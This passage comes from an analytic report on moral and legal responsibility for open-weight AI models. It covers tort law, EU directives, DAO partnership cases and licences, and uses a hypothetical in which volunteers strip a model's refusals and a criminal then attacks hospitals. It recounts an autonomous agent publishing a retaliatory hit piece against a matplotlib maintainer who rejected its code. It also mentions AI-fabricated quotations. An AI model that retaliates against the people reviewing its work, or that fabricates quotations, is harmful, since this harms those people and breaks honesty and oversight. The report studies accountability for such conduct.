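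Schmid objects that one passenger may have called the police and asked the others to help her, but got no response. The passengers still failed as a group, but she did nothing wrong, so the group's blame can't extend to every member. Schmid adds in *Holding Random Collections Collectively Responsible* (2017) that blaming people for not organizing leaves out what matters most, which is that they didn't stop the beating. He thinks the passengers are collectively to blame if they knew, or should have known, that stopping it was something for them to do together.

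Another reply is that Held's passengers aren't a random collection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stanley Bates pointed out in 1971 that they face the same problem and can talk to one another. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, explains why some such link is necessary. Suppose someone dies under a girder that any two people could have lifted. Every pair of people who didn't lift it is equally involved as a cause, including pairs who never knew about the accident, and it would be unjust to blame them all. Petersson therefore requires that members see themselves as part of a group that acts together, and that seeing themselves this way helps explain their behaviour.

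The volunteers pass this test more easily than the passengers because they share an aim, divide up the work and talk to one another, and they acted together instead of merely failing to act. But they don't all deserve the same blame. A member who thought the stripped model was for writing crime novels is less to blame than one who advertised it to hackers. And knowing that the group is blameworthy doesn't help the hospitals much if nobody can find its members.

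Held's argument may matter more for the laboratories, since none of them alone can limit the combined risk of everyone's releases. But the leading developers are few, they know of one another, and they could try to agree on tests every model must pass before release. If they never try, they can be blamed for failing to organize. A laboratory that proposed such an agreement and found no partners would not share that blame, just as the passenger who asked for help would not.

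The argument doesn't extend to everyone who downloads an open model. Thousands of people who use it for ordinary work can't easily coordinate and have no obvious joint action to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even when groups could act, it must also be fair to expect them to, given their other obligations.

### Control, foreseeability and benefit

People might divide responsibility for the hospital attack using any of three principles. Under the control principle, responsibility belongs to those who could have changed the outcome. Under the foreseeability principle, it belongs to those who should have expected the harm. Under the benefit principle, those who gain from an activity should bear its costs.

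Under Thompson's amended test, all four parties caused the attack, even if the criminal could have found the same file on another site. The principles don't change that, but they do affect the other three senses of responsibility. Suppose the release brought the laboratory new paying customers, the hosting site earned a little from the extra traffic, the volunteers worked for nothing, and the hospitals paid the ransom.

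| Sense and party | Control | Foreseeability | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty: laboratory | Strong before release, weak after | Strong | Strong |
| Duty: volunteers | Strong | Strong | None |
| Duty: host | Some | Strong after the complaint | Some |
| Duty: criminal | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Blame: laboratory | Some, for releasing the model | Some, given its test results | Strong |
| Blame: volunteers | Some, for removing the refusals | Strong | None |
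| Blame: host | Some, for leaving the file up | Some | Some |
| Blame: criminal | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Repair: laboratory | Can advise, but can't recall the model | Some | Largest share after the criminal |
| Repair: volunteers | Can do little | Strong | None |
| Repair: host | Can delete its own copy | Some | Small share |
| Repair: criminal | Can unlock the hospitals' computers | Strong | At least the ransom |

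The sharpest disagreement is about the volunteers, who removed the protection and should have expected someone to abuse the result. They gained nothing, so under the benefit principle they owe nothing. Benefit is also a poor guide to who did wrong. If the hospitals had refused to pay, the criminal would have gained nothing but been just as guilty.

The control principle has a different weakness, which is that the laboratory had no control over the model at the time of the attack. If that excused it, a company could escape responsibility by publishing its weights, while a competitor that kept its model private and monitored it imperfectly would remain responsible. So responsibility should depend on the control the laboratory had when it decided to publish. In the essay, Drupal's founder accepts this for the most dangerous models, whose release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful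 control.

Basing blame on what people could foresee can reward them for not looking. A host that never reads complaints knows less about what it is hosting, and might claim that it couldn't have expected the attack. Thompson's rule against negligent ignorance does not allow this excuse. Hosts can also act when they want to. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how GitHub quickly disabled some deepfake models after users complained, but did not disable a well-known face-swapping project.

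Control and foreseeability together are the best basis for assigning blame. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly recommends dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, and does not include benefit as a factor.

There is a stronger case for using benefit to decide who pays for repair, since the criminal may be penniless and the volunteers impossible to find. Suppose the attack cost the hospitals $50 million, and the release earned the laboratory $9 million and the host $1 million. If only those two can pay, and they split the cost in proportion to what they earned, the laboratory would owe $45 million and the host $5 million. If they split it by fault instead, and the laboratory's decision to publish was as serious a fault as the host's neglect of the complaint, each would owe $25 million.

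Besides the companies, thousands of people benefit from using the model for free, perhaps including some of the hospitals. Under the benefit principle, they should contribute too, which would be more like a tax or a shared insurance fund than a penalty for wrongdoing.

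## Can those who release a model be sued for what others do with it?

A court hearing a case about the hospital attack would decide whether particular defendants owe money to the people suing them, not how to divide up all the moral blame. In the United States, it would mainly apply tort law, the largely judge-made rules that let people claim compensation for wrongful harm. The criminal is plainly liable but may have no money, and the volunteers who removed the model's refusals are hard to find, so the patients' families would probably sue the laboratory that published the weights. They would have a serious claim, but no court appears to have ruled yet on whether the developer of an open model must pay for harm that others did with it.

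### What the families would have to prove

The most likely claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The families would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm normally has a legal duty to take care, even if the risk is that someone else will commit a crime. In 2008, for example, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that an organization holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. But judges can make exceptions when liability would do the public too much harm. They have ruled, for instance, that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have valid driving licences.

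Some people in the AI industry want a similar exception for models. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that only products built for particular needs should create liability, not the models underneath. Ramakrishnan calls complete protection indefensible, but accepts that judges may have to limit the duty, because nobody could foresee or insure against every misuse of a general-purpose model. That concern is weaker in the hospital case, because the laboratory's own tests had revealed the danger.

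Breach means falling short of reasonable care. The families could argue that the laboratory should have filtered the training data, given defenders early access, or kept the weights private. The laboratory could reply that its release added little risk because similar models were already available, and that the release also benefited defenders. Both replies are relevant because negligence law weighs an action's risks against its benefits.

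The laboratory might also argue, as Nobel and colleagues expect developers to, that nobody knows how to make safeguards that users can't remove, and that the law can't demand the impossible. But the laboratory could have chosen not to publish the model, which weakens this defence. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about someone hit by a ball from a cricket ground, one judge said that if people can't play somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all.

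Causation is probably the hardest part. The families would have to show that the criminal used this model, and that the attack would not have succeeded without it. The criminal ran the model privately, so the laboratory has no records of its use, as the developer of a closed model would. If a rival model would have worked just as well, the laboratory could argue that the attack would have happened anyway. The families would also have to connect the harm to the laboratory's carelessness. If they allege that it skipped a safety test, for instance, they must show that the test would have led it to act differently.

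Courts sometimes relax these requirements. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that a jury could conclude that a careless act caused an accident if the act had increased the chance of that kind of accident. In lawsuits over DES, a drug that many companies made, courts let victims who couldn't identify the manufacturer collect damages from companies in proportion to their market shares. This approach might help families who can't tell which open model the criminal used. But the DES makers all sold the same drug, whereas models differ in what they can do.

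Ramakrishnan points out that developers also have a legal incentive to publish a model's weights, the riskier way to release it, because victims will then find it harder to prove which model an attacker used.

Damage is the easiest part for the families to prove, since patients died. It might be harder for the hospitals, because the economic loss rule generally prevents people from recovering in negligence for purely financial harm. That could stop the hospitals from recovering the ransom and the income lost from cancelled operations.

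### Does the criminal's act break the chain?

The laboratory would surely argue that the criminal caused the deaths. A deliberate crime can break the legal chain between a careless act and the harm that follows, but not if the act was careless because such a crime was likely. A guard who leaves a bank vault open can't escape responsibility by blaming the thief, because the vault was supposed to be closed to prevent theft.

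The same reasoning applies to a model that is good at hacking, since the main reason not to publish it is that criminals might use it. The chain would be more likely to break if the harm were of a kind nobody had expected. For example, if a model with no known talent for chemistry helped someone make a poison, its developer could more easily argue that it couldn't have been expected to guard against that danger.

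The volunteers who removed the safeguards also probably didn't break the chain of causation between the release and the attack, because removing safeguards is now so cheap and common that the laboratory should have expected it. But this doesn't prove the release was careless, since a developer can foresee some misuse of almost any useful model.

### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks they should also apply it to the most advanced AI. He argues that some dangerous behaviour is impossible to predict or prevent, so a court would find no precaution that the defendant failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent,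 as in the drug case.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all of a model's harms while receiving only some of its benefits. Suppose a free model is worth $1 billion to the public, earns its developer $50 million, and leads to $100 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Under strict liability the developer would lose $50 million by releasing the model, so it would keep the model to itself, and the public would be $900 million worse off. Under negligence it would release the model, but the victims would bear the $100 million. The objection is especially strong for open models, because their developers give so much of the value away. Weil answers that governments should subsidize the benefits separately, but the right subsidy would be very hard to work out for a technology with so many uses.

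Judges may not adopt strict liability anyway. They have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. Under the latest version of the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity in common use also can't count as abnormally dangerous. As more developers release models that can hack, each release will look less abnormal. In the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

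Product liability is a separate set of rules about defective products. When the complaint is about a product's design, courts often weigh risks against benefits much as they do in negligence cases, so these rules can be less strict than their reputation suggests. The families might also struggle to show that the model was defective, since it did what the criminal wanted.

These rules also apply only to commercial sellers and distributors. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers arguably qualifies, according to Ramakrishnan, but someone with no commercial motive almost certainly doesn't. Courts could drop that requirement, but then a hobbyist who put a flawed model into a free app could be liable along with the model's developer, because everyone in the chain of distribution can be liable for a defective product.

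The first rulings on chatbots concern models that companies ran themselves. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a Florida boy's suicide, a federal trial court ruled that a chatbot was a product, which let the case continue but did not establish that the company was liable. By August 2026 OpenAI faced about a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT, and California has since sued the company over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. None of these cases tests whether a developer is liable after giving up control of its model.

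### Should people who give code away have special protection?

Much commercial software contains code that somebody gave away. About 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects have only one maintainer, according to a count in Choi (2025), *Tainted Source Code*. That person may not know who uses the code, and the cost of defending even a meritless lawsuit could ruin them. If volunteers stopped publishing, everyone who builds on their work would lose, and large companies that can afford lawyers would face less competition. This is the best case for protecting volunteers from liability, and most scholars seem to accept it. Choi cites a review of legal scholarship that found no article in favour of making open-source developers liable.

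In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu wants a similar exemption for AI systems that are fully open and non-commercial, but admits that openness may increase misuse. The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 already gives limited protection to individuals who volunteer for non-profit organizations, though not to the organizations themselves, and it excludes reckless or criminal conduct. A loose group of strangers who deliberately removed a model's refusals would probably not qualify.

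Bryan Choi sets out the case for protection in detail but rejects it. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) compares immunity for open-source AI to an old doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. Courts have largely abandoned that doctrine, because doing good in general is no excuse for carelessly injuring someone. *Tainted Source Code* draws the same lesson from donated food. Under traditional judge-made rules, someone who gives away contaminated food is as liable as someone who sells it. Legislatures later gave food donors limited protection, and Choi wants similar limits on any protection for people who donate code.

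A near-disaster in 2024 shows why this question is difficult. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained XZ Utils, a data compression program that comes with almost every Linux system. Strangers using false names spent about two years winning his trust and pressing for control of the project, then hid a back door in an update. Another volunteer happened to notice it before it spread widely. If it had, the victims could not have sued the attackers. Collin would have been easy to find, but he was hardly the right person to pay for the damage.

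Choi's comparison is most persuasive against a company that publishes weights for commercial advantage and then asks for the protection due to a volunteer. It is less persuasive for someone like Collin, though limited protection for honest mistakes would help in such cases. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open and closed AI to the same standards and protect only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions.

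Nobel and colleagues think what a developer publishes matters more than whether it counts as "open". Suppose the laboratory had published its hacking test results along with the weights. The results would help outsiders judge the danger, but they would also help the families prove the laboratory knew about it. The weights made the attack possible, yet once they spread, the laboratory can say it no longer controlled them. Nobel and colleagues would reverse these incentives by protecting developers who publish information that helps outsiders check a model, and penalizing those who recklessly release dangerous weights.

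They offer this as a research agenda, so they leave open how a court would recognize a dangerous set of weights. They also warn that the constitutional right to free speech might limit such a law. American courts in the 1990s treated an encryption program's code as protected speech, but it is unclear whether they would treat weights the same way.

Ramakrishnan prefers ordinary negligence, with some changes. If a model did something that would be a crime if a person did it, such as stealing on its own initiative, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. An advantage of negligence is that a court can consider what care was reasonable for each defendant, and expect more of a rich laboratory with worrying test results than of a student who publishes a small model.

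But negligence law can also penalize a developer for testing its model. The families would have had less evidence against a laboratory that never tested. They could argue that the lack of testing was careless, but they would then have to prove what the tests would have found. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits alone are a poor way to govern advanced AI, and that government bodies or independent experts must check that developers investigate the risks.

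### What a licence can do

Almost every open-source licence states that the work comes "as is", without warranty, and that its developer accepts no liability. American courts generally enforce such terms against people who accepted them, particularly when the loss is purely financial. So if a company built a product on an open-source model and lost money because the model worked badly, it would probably have no claim against the developer.

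The patients never accepted the licence, so the laboratory can't use it to defeat their families' claims. A clause forbidding hacking might count as a small precaution, but it wouldn't help much because the laboratory knew it had no way to enforce the clause against a criminal. A licence can also require users to reimburse the developer if it is sued over what they did with the model, but that promise is worthless if the user is anonymous or has no money.

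### Dividing the damages

Suppose a company uses a modified open model to run its chemical plant, and the model causes an explosion that costs workers and neighbours $100 million. A court assigns 20% of the fault to the developer of the base model, 50% to an anonymous adapter who removed a safeguard, and 30% to the company that deployed it. The company is bankrupt, and nobody can find the adapter.

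Some American states make each defendant pay only its own share, a rule called several liability. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect everything from any one defendant, which must then try to recover the others' shares. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering. The last row assumes that $60 million of the loss is economic.

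| Rule | Developer pays | Victims are left with a loss of |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $20 million | $80 million |
| Any defendant can be made to pay all | $100 million | Nothing |
| California's mixture | $68 million | $32 million |

If victims can find only a defendant that was 20% at fault, joint liability makes it pay for the whole loss, while several liability leaves the victims with the other 80%. The choice matters less for a closed model, where most of the fault usually belongs to one company that victims can find. With open models, victims may often be unable to find some of those at fault. Joint liability would then give them a strong reason to sue the richest developer, even if others were more at fault. It would also make developers think harder before releasing a model.

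### When the loss is larger than anyone's assets

Neither rule helps victims much after a catastrophe. Suppose an attack causes $200 billion of damage and the only defendant anyone can find is a developer worth $5 billion. Even a 20% share would be $40 billion, so the victims would get at most $5 billion under either rule, or 2.5% of their loss.

The cap on what a developer can lose also gives it less reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan's example uses the same two figures and three possible safety programmes. The last two columns of the table below show the results if the developer is strictly liable and loses everything in a catastrophe.

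| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

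The comprehensive programme is best for the public, because it prevents $800 million more expected harm than the advanced one and costs only $150 million more. But a developer that cared only about money would choose the basic programme.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a careful developer can escape liability. The figures support this if courts require the advanced programme. The developer would adopt it, because $50 million with no liability is cheaper than the basic programme's $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would save money by sticking with the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

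Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive, and it would also pay the victims. If a developer had to insure against the full $200 billion, and the insurer charged exactly the expected harm, the premium would be $2 billion with the basic programme and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The comprehensive programme would be the cheapest choice, at $400 million including the premium.

However, no ordinary insurer could cover a loss that large alone. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* suggests a shared scheme like the one for American nuclear power, which has federal support, but notes that nobody has good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk. Without such models, an insurer can't tell how much a safety programme is worth. Small developers might also be unable to get insurance at any price, and the requirement would then ban them from releasing a model.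 *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) treats the availability of insurance as relevant to how much liability is reasonable.

Another approach is to make developers pay while they still can. Courts already award punitive damages, on top of compensation, against defendants who recklessly disregarded others' safety. Courts could also award these damages after a near miss, a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. If there were 50 near misses for every $200 billion catastrophe, adding $4 billion to the damages for each near miss would cover the expected cost of the catastrophe, and a company worth $5 billion could pay that amount once.

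Such awards would face a constitutional obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If a near miss did $10 million of harm, a $4 billion award would be 400 times the compensation. The approach also depends on smaller incidents happening before catastrophes, and on victims being able to trace those incidents to a particular developer. Tracing them is harder when attackers run the model privately.

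### The European Union's new rules

A revised Product Liability Directive applies in the European Union from December 9, 2026. It covers products that go on the market after that date, so it will not apply to the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights that Moonshot published in November. The directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult, and a manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

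The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its preamble, this is to avoid hampering innovation and research. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, while the volunteers who wrote it are not.

This protects hobbyists, but its effect on AI companies is less clear. Charging for a model is commercial. Publishing the weights for free to attract customers to a paid service might be too, but courts will have to decide. They may also have to decide whether a model counts as open-source if its weights are public but its training code is secret.

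The directive would probably do little for the families in the hospital case, because they would still have to show that a model which did what its user wanted was defective. They might have a stronger claim against whoever made the hospitals' software, if a security flaw let the criminal in. The hospitals couldn't use the directive, because only individuals can claim under it. The exclusion for open-source software doesn't stop anyone from suing under a country's ordinary negligence law, so the volunteers could still be liable if anyone found them.

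## Who answers for a project that has no legal owner?

Victims in the hospital case can sue each volunteer for their own carelessness, even though the volunteers never formed a company. A court may also let victims sue the group under its own name, or treat its members as business partners who owe the group's debts. No court appears to have done this to a group that built an AI model. The closest precedents are cases in which American courts did so to groups that run cryptocurrency services.

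### Most AI collaborations have somebody to sue

BigScience, which released the model BLOOM in 2022, was a research workshop with more than a thousand participants, not a company. But Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the model was trained on a French public supercomputer. If BLOOM had caused serious harm, lawyers would have started with Hugging Face and the supercomputer's operator, even though most of the contributors worked for neither.

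EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord and became a non-profit in 2023. By then it had released the models GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. A new organization doesn't automatically take on liability for what its founders did earlier, so someone harmed by one of those models might have had to sue individual volunteers.

Bittensor, the network behind Covenant-72B, is harder to classify. People who hold its token influence which projects get paid by staking tokens on them. Covenant AI would be an obvious defendant in a lawsuit over Covenant-72B. If Teutonic-I, whose contestants each chose their own training data, caused harm, a victim could sue the organizers for running the contest without safety checks, or try to show that everyone who shared in the business was a partner in it.

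Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known start-ups in decentralized training had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, so a victim might be able to collect some compensation. But they warn that a fully decentralized network might have "no obvious point of accountability".

### Becoming a partner by accident

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions by a vote of its token holders and carries out many of them through programs on a blockchain. In 2021 the founders of a trading service called bZx transferred control of it from their company to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator, sued the DAO in 2022, accusing it of offering illegal trading. The CFTC delivered the legal papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post on the DAO's forum.

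In December 2022 the judge accepted that the CFTC had adequately alleged that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, which can be sued in its own name under California law. Nobody appeared for the DAO, so the CFTC won by default in June 2023. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website shut down. *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* is a weak precedent because no defendant contested the case, and it left open whether individual members would have to pay.

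Nineteen people sued the same organization and its members for negligence after a hacker stole users' money. The defendants included its founders and several companies. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed only part of the case. Negligence is also the most likely claim against people who build AI, so in that respect this case is a closer precedent than the better-known ones about financial regulation.

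Judge Vince Chhabria gave the most detailed reasoning in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency, deposits it to earn rewards for checking transactions, and keeps 5% of the rewards, about $50 million a year. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens, sold them at a loss, and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities. One founder lived in Cyprus, another lived in a remote Australian territory, and nobody knew where the third was. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms that had bought tokens.

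Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Unless they have agreed otherwise, each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts. For the investment firms, the question was which of them had helped run the business.

| Firm | What Samuels alleged | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | Bought 100 million tokens, guided development and wrote code | Stays in the case |
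| Andreessen Horowitz | Bought $70 million of tokens and announced it would take part in governance | Stays in the case |
| Dragonfly | Bought $25 million of tokens and voted to sell itself more | Stays in the case, though Chhabria found it a closer call |
| Robot Ventures | Bought tokens and had relevant expertise | Dismissed, because nothing showed it took part in governance |

The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so Chhabria had to assume that Samuels's allegations were true. The evidence might show that only the founders were partners, or that everyone who held a token was. The court in *Sarcuni* accepted broader allegations than Samuels's, which covered only those able to participate meaningfully. Chhabria notes that partners may not be liable for what happened before they joined. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability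 Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, may therefore overstate the danger when it warns that later token buyers could take on almost unlimited liability for the organization's past.

If courts applied the same test to a training network, someone who lent it a graphics card and never voted would probably not be liable. Someone who voted on the training data and shared in the profits might be liable for everything the network did. That seems fair because voters have more control, but it gives cautious people a reason to stay out of decisions, including those about safety. A few reckless people could end up running a network that has many passive owners.

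### Code that keeps running without its makers

A company called Dolphin appeared in the Lido case to argue that Lido was only software, free for anyone to copy and run, and that nobody can sue software. Chhabria replied that Samuels was suing the people who operated one particular copy. They had a treasury and more than 70 employees, and they made decisions by voting.

The argument worked better for Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's cryptocurrency together so that outsiders can't trace who sent money to whom. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or remove its main programs. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the service because North Korean hackers, among others, had used it to launder stolen money, and six users sued.

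In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled for the users in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block foreigners' "property", and the court held that the unchangeable programs weren't property because nobody could own them, control them or stop others from using them. The programs kept running throughout the sanctions, which the Treasury lifted in March 2025.

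Federal prosecutors still charged Roman Storm, one of the founding developers, with conspiring to launder money, break sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of the last charge but couldn't agree on the other two. The prosecution relied on what Storm and the other founders did around the unchangeable programs, such as running a website that made the programs easy to use and profiting from the service.

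Courts have gone in two directions. They may hold active participants personally responsible, even if those people never formed an organization and called themselves a community. They may also find that a law written for property does not cover the code. An order against the participants is of little use if the code runs without them, since a government could jail every developer of an unchangeable program and still be unable to turn it off.

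### AI models are not blockchain programs

*Van Loon* is a narrow ruling. The court interpreted one word in a sanctions law and didn't decide whether people who release uncontrollable software are liable for the harm it does. Open weights also differ from the Tornado Cash programs in a way that helps regulators. A blockchain program runs on thousands of computers whose owners are paid to keep the chain going, whereas weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto a chip. Every running copy therefore has an operator, even if nobody can find them. Developers also usually publish weights under a licence, which makes it harder for them to claim that nobody has rights over the model.

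AI is harder in other ways. Samuels could look for partners in the blockchain's public record of the DAO's votes and token holdings, and Lido had a treasury. The people who download and modify a model leave no such record, and they may have no shared money to collect.

A partnership requires a business run for profit, so the category fits BigScience's volunteers badly. A court could still call them an unincorporated association, but under California law, members of a nonprofit association aren't liable for its debts merely because they are members. Victims would have to prove what each volunteer did wrong.

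Partnership law fits much better when a network pays its contributors. Pluralis wants its contributors to own a model collectively and earn money from its use, which is close to the definition of a partnership. Its investors would normally be protected from personal liability as shareholders in a company, but contributors who owned and ran the model directly might not be.

### Giving the group a legal form

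Eric Goldman's blog suggests forming a legal entity. Several governments have made this easier. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021, and since 2024 it has also offered a legal structure for decentralized nonprofit associations with at least 100 members. Such an association can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and its members aren't liable for its debts merely because they belong to it.

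Registering a network as a legal entity gives victims someone to sue, but it can also leave them with less money. Suppose a training network with $2 million in its treasury causes $20 million of harm, and three rich investment firms help run it. If the network is an accidental partnership, the victims could collect the full $20 million from the firms. If it has registered, they would get at most $2 million unless they could prove that the firms themselves were careless. A legislature could narrow that gap by requiring networks to carry insurance in exchange for limited liability.

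The people most likely to cause harm are also the least likely to register, because a group that strips safeguards from models and uploads the results has little to gain from an official address.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, creates a role called the "open-source software steward". A steward is an organization, typically a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. It must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it is involved in development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Regulators can't fine it for failing to meet these obligations. The act's main duties apply from December 11, 2027.

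The law keeps the steward's duties light to avoid driving away organizations that support free software. For AI, a steward would be most useful as a point of contact. Researchers who found a dangerous flaw in an open model would know to report it to the steward, which could warn the companies that use the model.

But a steward must be a legal person, such as EleutherAI's non-profit, so a Discord server could not be one. The act also deals with security flaws in software, and it isn't obvious that a file of weights alone counts as software. A model that helps its user attack a hospital may have no security flaw in this sense.

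### An agent whose operator stayed hidden

So far the difficulty has been deciding which of several known people should be held responsible. But in February 2026, an AI agent harmed someone while nobody knew who was running it.

Matplotlib is a free, widely used set of tools for drawing charts in the programming language Python. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun, using an account named crabby-rathbun, submitted a change meant to make matplotlib slightly faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets AI models act on their own over long periods. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and because the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. Willison (2026) recounts that the account responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

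In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. Public records of the agent's activity show that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that it was acting autonomously.

About a week later, the operator came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a kind of social experiment in fixing bugs in scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent's instructions called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down, but not to be an "asshole". When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

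Shambaugh's personal estimate is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Nobody can check the operator's story. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, which probably destroyed the best evidence.

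The operator can plausibly be blamed under any of the three versions. Someone who gives an agent a combative personality and a public blog, then tells it not to ask before replying, should expect trouble. According to a comment from the agent's account, the operator had less control than a boss has over an employee, because an operator can only add a note to the instructions. But the operator could also switch the agent off, and eventually did.

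In one part of the same story, accountability worked normally. The news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article with quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. As Shambaugh points out, readers knew whom to be angry with. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologized.

### Tracing an agent to a person

Shambaugh calls for rules with four parts:

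- AI agents would have to identify themselves as such.
- Operators would be liable for what their agents do.
- Someone would be able to trace each agent to its owner.
- Online platforms would have to enforce these rules.

Liability is the simplest part to write into law. If operators were liable for their agents' acts whether or not they had ordered them, as dog owners are in some places, a court wouldn't have to choose among Shambaugh's three versions. But the rule would be useless against an operator nobody could find.

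To make agents traceable without publishing everyone's name, a platform could verify the person behind each agent, show the public only a number, as with a car's licence plate, and reveal the name if a court ordered it to. Shambaugh used a simpler check when he asked the operator to come forward. Anyone claiming the agent had to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This proves that the claimant controls the agent without revealing who they are, so it helps rule out false claims but doesn't help with lawsuits.

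Enforcement would be difficult because agents can pose as people, and people also pose as agents. Shambaugh cites an early study estimating that humans produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. To reliably tell the two apart, a platform might have to verify every user, which would end anonymity for people who need it and cost small volunteer sites more than they could afford.

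The companies that supply models could help identify an agent's operator in some cases. The operator in the matplotlib case switched between models from several companies, so each company saw only part of the agent's activity, but their combined records might have identified the operator. If the operator had run an open model at home, investigators would have had to rely on the outside services the agent needed, such as its code host, email provider or blog host.

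Even a perfect register of agents would fail against an agent that spreads by breaking into other people's computers, as models have done in tests. Anyone tracing the agent would first find the owner of a hijacked computer, who is another victim.

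## Do licences and hosting sites keep modified copies accountable?

Developers who publish a model's weights can't monitor how people use them, but they can attach rules. A responsible-use licence lists forbidden uses, such as writing malware, and typically requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on the same rules. If everyone complied, the web page for each modified version would show where it came from and what its users may not do. In practice, the rules usually disappear after a few rounds of modification, and a developer might struggle to enforce them even where they remain.

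### Most popular models have no such rules

Responsible-use licences spread quickly at first. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that the share of model repositories on Hugging Face using OpenRAIL, a family of these licences, rose from 0.54% in September 2022 to 9.81% four months later. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) counted 127 different restrictions in the policies of 30 developers. Only seven of the policies explicitly mentioned weapons, although broader clauses in the others may cover them.

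*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% referred to a use policy. Another 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let people do almost anything with a model. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither their licences nor their model cards (the descriptions on their download pages) mention it.

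Even Meta, whose Llama licences forbid some uses, released its newer open model, Muse Glimmer, under a plain Apache 2.0 licence, according to Willison (2026). Most popular models therefore have no use restrictions that a modified copy could drop.

### How restrictions disappear

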